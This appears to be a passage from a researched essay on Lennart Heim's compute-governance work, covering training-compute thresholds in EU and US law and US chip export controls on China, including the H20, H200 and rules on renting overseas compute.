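Counting both stages still leaves gaps. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and regulators usually count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers also use models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, an unusually high share. Companies can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it run longer before it answers, and training compute doesn't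 measure those gains.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) predicted that a rapid move toward using more compute at inference would "derail" regulation based on training thresholds. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a version of the same analysis, says "potentially undermine" instead, which seems closer to the truth. Hard tasks have large inference costs at first, but the cost of any fixed level of capability falls quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains. The newest abilities therefore still go first to those who can pay for a lot of compute. After setting out all these problems, Epoch and its co-authors still saw a use for compute in choosing which models deserve scrutiny, which is almost exactly Heim and Koessler's position without their counting rule.

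Heim and Koessler had noted that pre-training might become less important, but they misjudged how quickly this would happen. Heim soon shifted his attention from the compute behind a single model to the total compute a country owns. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, in April 2025, he called that total the American advantage.

### The law in December 2026

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

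The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, not just pre-training. This follows a recital in the AI Act, which names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Developers may estimate the total from their hardware use or from the size of the model and its training data. The guidelines also address Heim and Koessler's worry about repeated measurement. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

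The United States has had no federal threshold since January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. States have since adopted the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A state agency will recommend updates to the definitions every year. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also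 uses 10^26 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

The number of models above the thresholds has grown quickly. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 developers had officially reported one model above 10^25 that was available in the EU, and outside estimates added a few more. No model had officially crossed 10^26. By June 2025, public estimates put more than 30 models above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

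These numbers are a particular problem for the EU. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as targeting models at or beyond the frontier, which they placed between 10^25 and 10^26 in 2024. If the frontier grew fourfold a year, it would be almost 30 times as high by the end of 2026. The Commission can raise the threshold, but then more models like DeepSeek's would fall below it.

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts. The figure covers only the final training run. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies

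6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Adding a fifth to that figure for reinforcement learning brings R1, the reasoning model built on the base model, to only about 4 × 10^24. R1 was one of the best-known reasoning models of early 2025, and it would have fallen below the threshold on either method of counting. This supports Hooker's objection better than any evidence in her essay.

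### Buying time

Heim had helped to explain such cases before they happened. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modeled what happens as training gets cheaper. If a developer invests *i* dollars, performance is

*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)).

Here *f*_h turns dollars into operations and improves with better hardware, while *f*_a turns operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. The paper's separate trends for hardware and algorithms nearly explain this drop. Over four years, doubling the operations per dollar every two years gives a factor of 4, and halving the compute needed every nine months gives a factor of about 40, for a combined factor of about 160.

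Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest companies, get better performance from the same budget. If a new capability first appears at a high level of performance, the biggest spenders reach it first and others follow. A threshold near the frontier can therefore cover the company that first develops a dangerous capability but not one that reproduces it with less compute two years later.

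Pilz and colleagues concluded that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The benefit depends on how governments use the time before a dangerous capability spreads. They could require leading companies to share what they find, then prepare defenses. Defenders could use strong models to look for software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. This interval may be short, and it ends at once if a developer publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if models approach a ceiling beyond which better performance adds little.

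In his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim similarly said he thought compute governance would gain some years, but doubted that anyone could stop access to powerful models forever. Wiblin imagined AI "sentinels" that would watch the internet and fight off hostile systems too quickly for people to follow. Heim would not commit to that scenario, but he expected that defenders would usually have better models than attackers and that most people would not want to do harm.

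In 2024 Heim and four co-authors developed the idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They grouped measures into those that help society avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or repair the damage. Their examples of harmful uses included election manipulation and cyberterrorism.

Adaptation will be hardest where attack is easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues gave the example of biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In such fields, they wrote, governments may have to restrict the capability itself, possibly with a moratorium on some kinds of research.

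## What did he argue about chip exports to China, and what happened?

The US government has used its power over compute most forcefully against China. Export controls require a license to sell certain goods abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The US began keeping ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China in 2018 and began restricting AI chip exports there in October 2022. Heim supported these controls while he was at RAND, though he often complained about how the government ran them.

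### Chips designed to fit the rules

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two limits. The first concerned speed. Regulators multiply a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. By this measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), the A100 scores

312 × 16 = 4,992,

slightly above the limit of 4,800. The second limit concerned interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept its chips just as fast, slowed their connections, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim blamed errors in the rule's specifications and said these chips had enabled DeepSeek's rise.

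BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023 and set lower speed limits for many chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 against a new limit of 2,400. A chip just under the limit needs no license, so Nvidia had a strong incentive to get close to it. Heim called this "the typical game" in *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast.

The H20 is about seven times slower than Nvidia's H100. But the rules did not limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, and there the H20 beats the H100. Bandwidth matters for inference because a model reads its weights from memory each time it produces a token. If the weights fill 40 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, as the H20 does, can produce at most

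4,000 ÷ 40 = 100 tokens per second

for a single user. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reads 3,200 gigabytes a second, the maximum is 80. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training and a very good one for answering questions. The rise of reasoning models, which need many more tokens for each answer, made it more useful still.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

Chinese companies could also access American chips through other countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) says the rule tried to trade access to American AI for geopolitical and technological concessions. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Heim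 explained that the rule used control over compute to keep the US and its partners ahead and manage security risks while still letting useful technology spread.

He went through the details in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The US and 18 friendly countries could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Everyone else was in a middle tier, with three ways to buy:

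- Orders below about 1,700 H100s needed little more than a notice to BIS.
- Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s.
- Big cloud companies from the top tier could get one authorization to build throughout the middle tier. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home.

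Authorized companies had to account for their chips twice a year, accept inspections and protect model weights from theft.

Heim thought something like this was necessary because a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia as easily as a Californian one can. He wanted to move the "unit of governance" from the chip, which smugglers can carry off, to computing power, which a trusted cloud company can monitor continuously. This applied his GovAI work on cloud providers to trade. He admitted that it had drawbacks, since export controls are blunt and more ordinary chips cross any fixed threshold as they improve.

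Critics feared that countries facing American paperwork would buy chips from China instead. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who appeared on the podcast with Heim, made most of the case against this. He said Chinese factories could not meet demand at home, and foreign buyers would have to rework software written for Nvidia's chips. Heim added that he had searched a database of about 700 AI systems and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, which is under 1% of the 260 entries that named their hardware. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also concluded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. Heim warned that the rule would most likely fail if officials assumed that would remain true.

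The framework also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. The research firm SemiAnalysis explained that this threshold would rise with the largest open model. Heim recognized that weights needed protection, because a thief who has them no longer needs the chips that trained them. But the exemption for published weights limits what the control can do, since keeping American weights at home achieves little if a Chinese lab publishes an equally good model.

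The government never enforced the framework. Companies objected, and so did foreign governments, including those of some European countries in the middle tier, such as Poland. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule.

In June 2026 BIS tried a more direct control on models, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable ones. It cited a possible way around the models' safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

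### Equal models, unequal compute

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington, Heim published the essay that RAND reissued as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*. He predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this would matter less than people feared because the US would still have far more computing power.

Heim compared compute to factories. A company with one factory can make an excellent product, but a competitor with ten can make more of it, try more new designs and spread its fixed costs further. A single training run uses only a fraction of a country's compute, so China could concentrate its chips on a few important models. It would then have fewer left for experiments, additional AI companies and serving customers. He also described AI systems as "virtual employees", and America could put about ten times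 as many of them to work if it had ten times the compute.

Heim's figure of "roughly 10 times" looks too high. A chart in the same essay gives the US 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) quotes Epoch AI estimates for early 2025 of 74.4% for the US and 11.5% for the rest of the world outside China. That leaves China with 14.1%, a ratio of 5.3. The US lead is still large, but only a little over half what Heim's figure implies.

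The forecast was close, as Chinese developers roughly matched American ones at times but did not stay level. A Stanford report, quoted by Futurism, found that R1 had briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, two months before Heim's essay appeared. American and Chinese models then alternated in first place several times. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7% on Arena, a ranking of AI systems. Later that year the economics blog Noahpinion still judged American models better, even after the strong Chinese releases Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos on one test of finding security flaws, with a score of 84.5%.

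A correct forecast does little to support Heim's argument, because the argument fits either outcome. If Chinese models had fallen behind, he could have credited the controls, and when they kept up, he could point to total compute. A better test is whether China's supply of chips is catching up. CNAS averaged two forecasts and expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, less than half of the about 900,000 that OpenAI alone was already using at the end of 2025. The two forecasts differ widely, but even the higher one leaves China far behind.

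Heim's argument is weaker on China's influence abroad. He wrote that a shortage of compute limits China's ability to offer AI services to other countries. However, Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, and foreign companies can run those models on American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that the shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers have shared with the world.

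### The dispute over the H20

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban in July. In August, President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales, and he called the chip obsolete. Heim, who had welcomed the ban, disagreed that the chip was obsolete and told ChinaTalk that no Chinese chip had memory as fast.

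Heim cared even more about how many chips were sold to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while Heim estimated American production at around 10 million. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s, five times Huawei's estimated output. Heim said that selling a few thousand would have been "a vastly different debate", and his one request to the government was to reduce the quantity.

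Heim would have given up the controls on AI chips before some others. Selling China the machines that print advanced circuits worried him much more, because chips lose their value within a few years while a machine keeps making new ones. He also wanted to keep controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with AI chips, which the US had restricted since December 2024. Beijing was reportedly asking for HBM in trade talks. Heim said that if he were running China, he would ask for it before H20 chips, because it would let Huawei build better chips. The 2026 production forecasts that CNAS used support him, since the lower one, 300,000 Huawei chips, assumes that a shortage of HBM limits output.

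He treated the case for selling as reasonable. He said the H20s would do little harm if AI did not prove decisive within four or five years, since much better chips would have replaced them by then. But he was unsure how soon AI would become decisive, and he wanted to guard against it happening within that time. He might have accepted the sales in return for a real security concession, but he called 15% of the revenue "just money".

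### How many H200s?

In January 2026 the administration went further and allowed sales of the H200, which is about seven times as fast as the H20. BIS would decide on licenses case by case. Each chip bound for China would first have to enter the United States for testing and incur a new 25% import tariff, which would work as an export fee.

The rule caps exports of each type of chip at half the number bought for use in the United States. Heim, by then independent, started from the roughly 2 million H200s that Nvidia had sold worldwide and got a ceiling near 1 million. CNAS, which drew on his earlier work to show which chips the rule covered, assumed that 85% of the 2 million had gone to American customers:

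2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000.

CNAS's method is closer to the wording of the rule, but its 2 million is an estimate based on Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million chips for the whole Hopper family, which includes the H100 and the H200. The administration can also approve exports above the cap at any time. Both ceilings are more than twice what CNAS expected China to make that year.

Actual sales were much lower. The first H200s did not reach China until the summer, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. The US had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese buyer, but in late August ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each, according to a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in a single quarter, as Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite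 US approval*, reported. At $30,000 each, a typical price that Heim had given in 2025, that is

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips,

less than a tenth of CNAS's ceiling. It was also only about 2% of the $107.6 billion that NVIDIA earned from data centers that quarter.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

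### Would selling more chips work better?

Many opponents of the controls argue that they speed up the development of China's chip industry. Hugging Face pointed out in October 2025 that Chinese chip production had grown faster as the controls tightened. By January 2026, Reuters had reported that China had apparently built a prototype of a type of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells. Heim answered that China regards a domestic chip industry as an "existential priority" and would build one anyway, helped by demand for smartphone chips.

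Events in 2026 mostly support him. When Washington offered H200s, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the Chinese government told companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing was protecting its chipmakers even when it could get American chips. But Heim conceded part of the objection when he said that Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's chips as a hedge because they never knew when Washington would cut off American ones. A policy that keeps changing may be worse than either a steady ban or steady sales, because it supplies China with chips while giving buyers a reason not to rely on them.

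Others want to keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick spoke of getting the country "addicted" to it, and a March opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) argued that the world's AI should continue to run on American chips and software. This dependence is real. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed its next model. Heim thought the dependence would not last, because a company has to make the switch only once. Google, for example, had moved to chips of its own design. The H200 episode also casts doubt on the strategy, because dependence gives the US leverage only if China fears losing the chips, and in early 2026 Beijing was turning them away.

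Heim suggested renting China computing power instead of selling it chips. American companies would still make money, and they could cut off a customer later, which they can't do once the chips are in China.

### Smuggling and rented chips

The objection that Chinese companies get around the controls is harder to answer. In the largest known breach, Huawei used another Chinese company as a front to order about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do a processor's computing) from TSMC. By Heim's estimate, the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, while estimates of smuggled chips were typically in the tens of thousands. The US tightened its rules for chip factories in January 2025 and again in November 2026.

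Inspections have not always helped. Goodrich described reports of a data center set up only to satisfy Nvidia's inspectors. After Nvidia checked it once, the owners packed up the chips and shipped them out.

Overseas data centers may be the larger gap, because Chinese companies could legally rent chips there. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that ByteDance was behind much of it. If Heim's estimates of China's compute count only the chips inside the country, they understate what Chinese companies can use.

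BIS moved to close this gap on November 16, 2026. Its new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported. The threshold is 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold works out to

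12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

That is less than half the size of the orders that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed with only a notice. Sellers now also need a license to send chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is very unusual. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

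The rule covers who uses computing power as well as where the chips are, as Heim had called for in January 2025. It also restricts renting, which in August 2025 he preferred to chip sales, though BIS can still license it.

Enforcement will depend heavily on what suppliers know about their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is necessary only if the supplier knows that a data center will serve such companies above the threshold. A front company like the one Huawei used could hide that. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The chips that run these systems can also run language models, so BIS will need a way to tell the two uses apart. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027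 to get a license.
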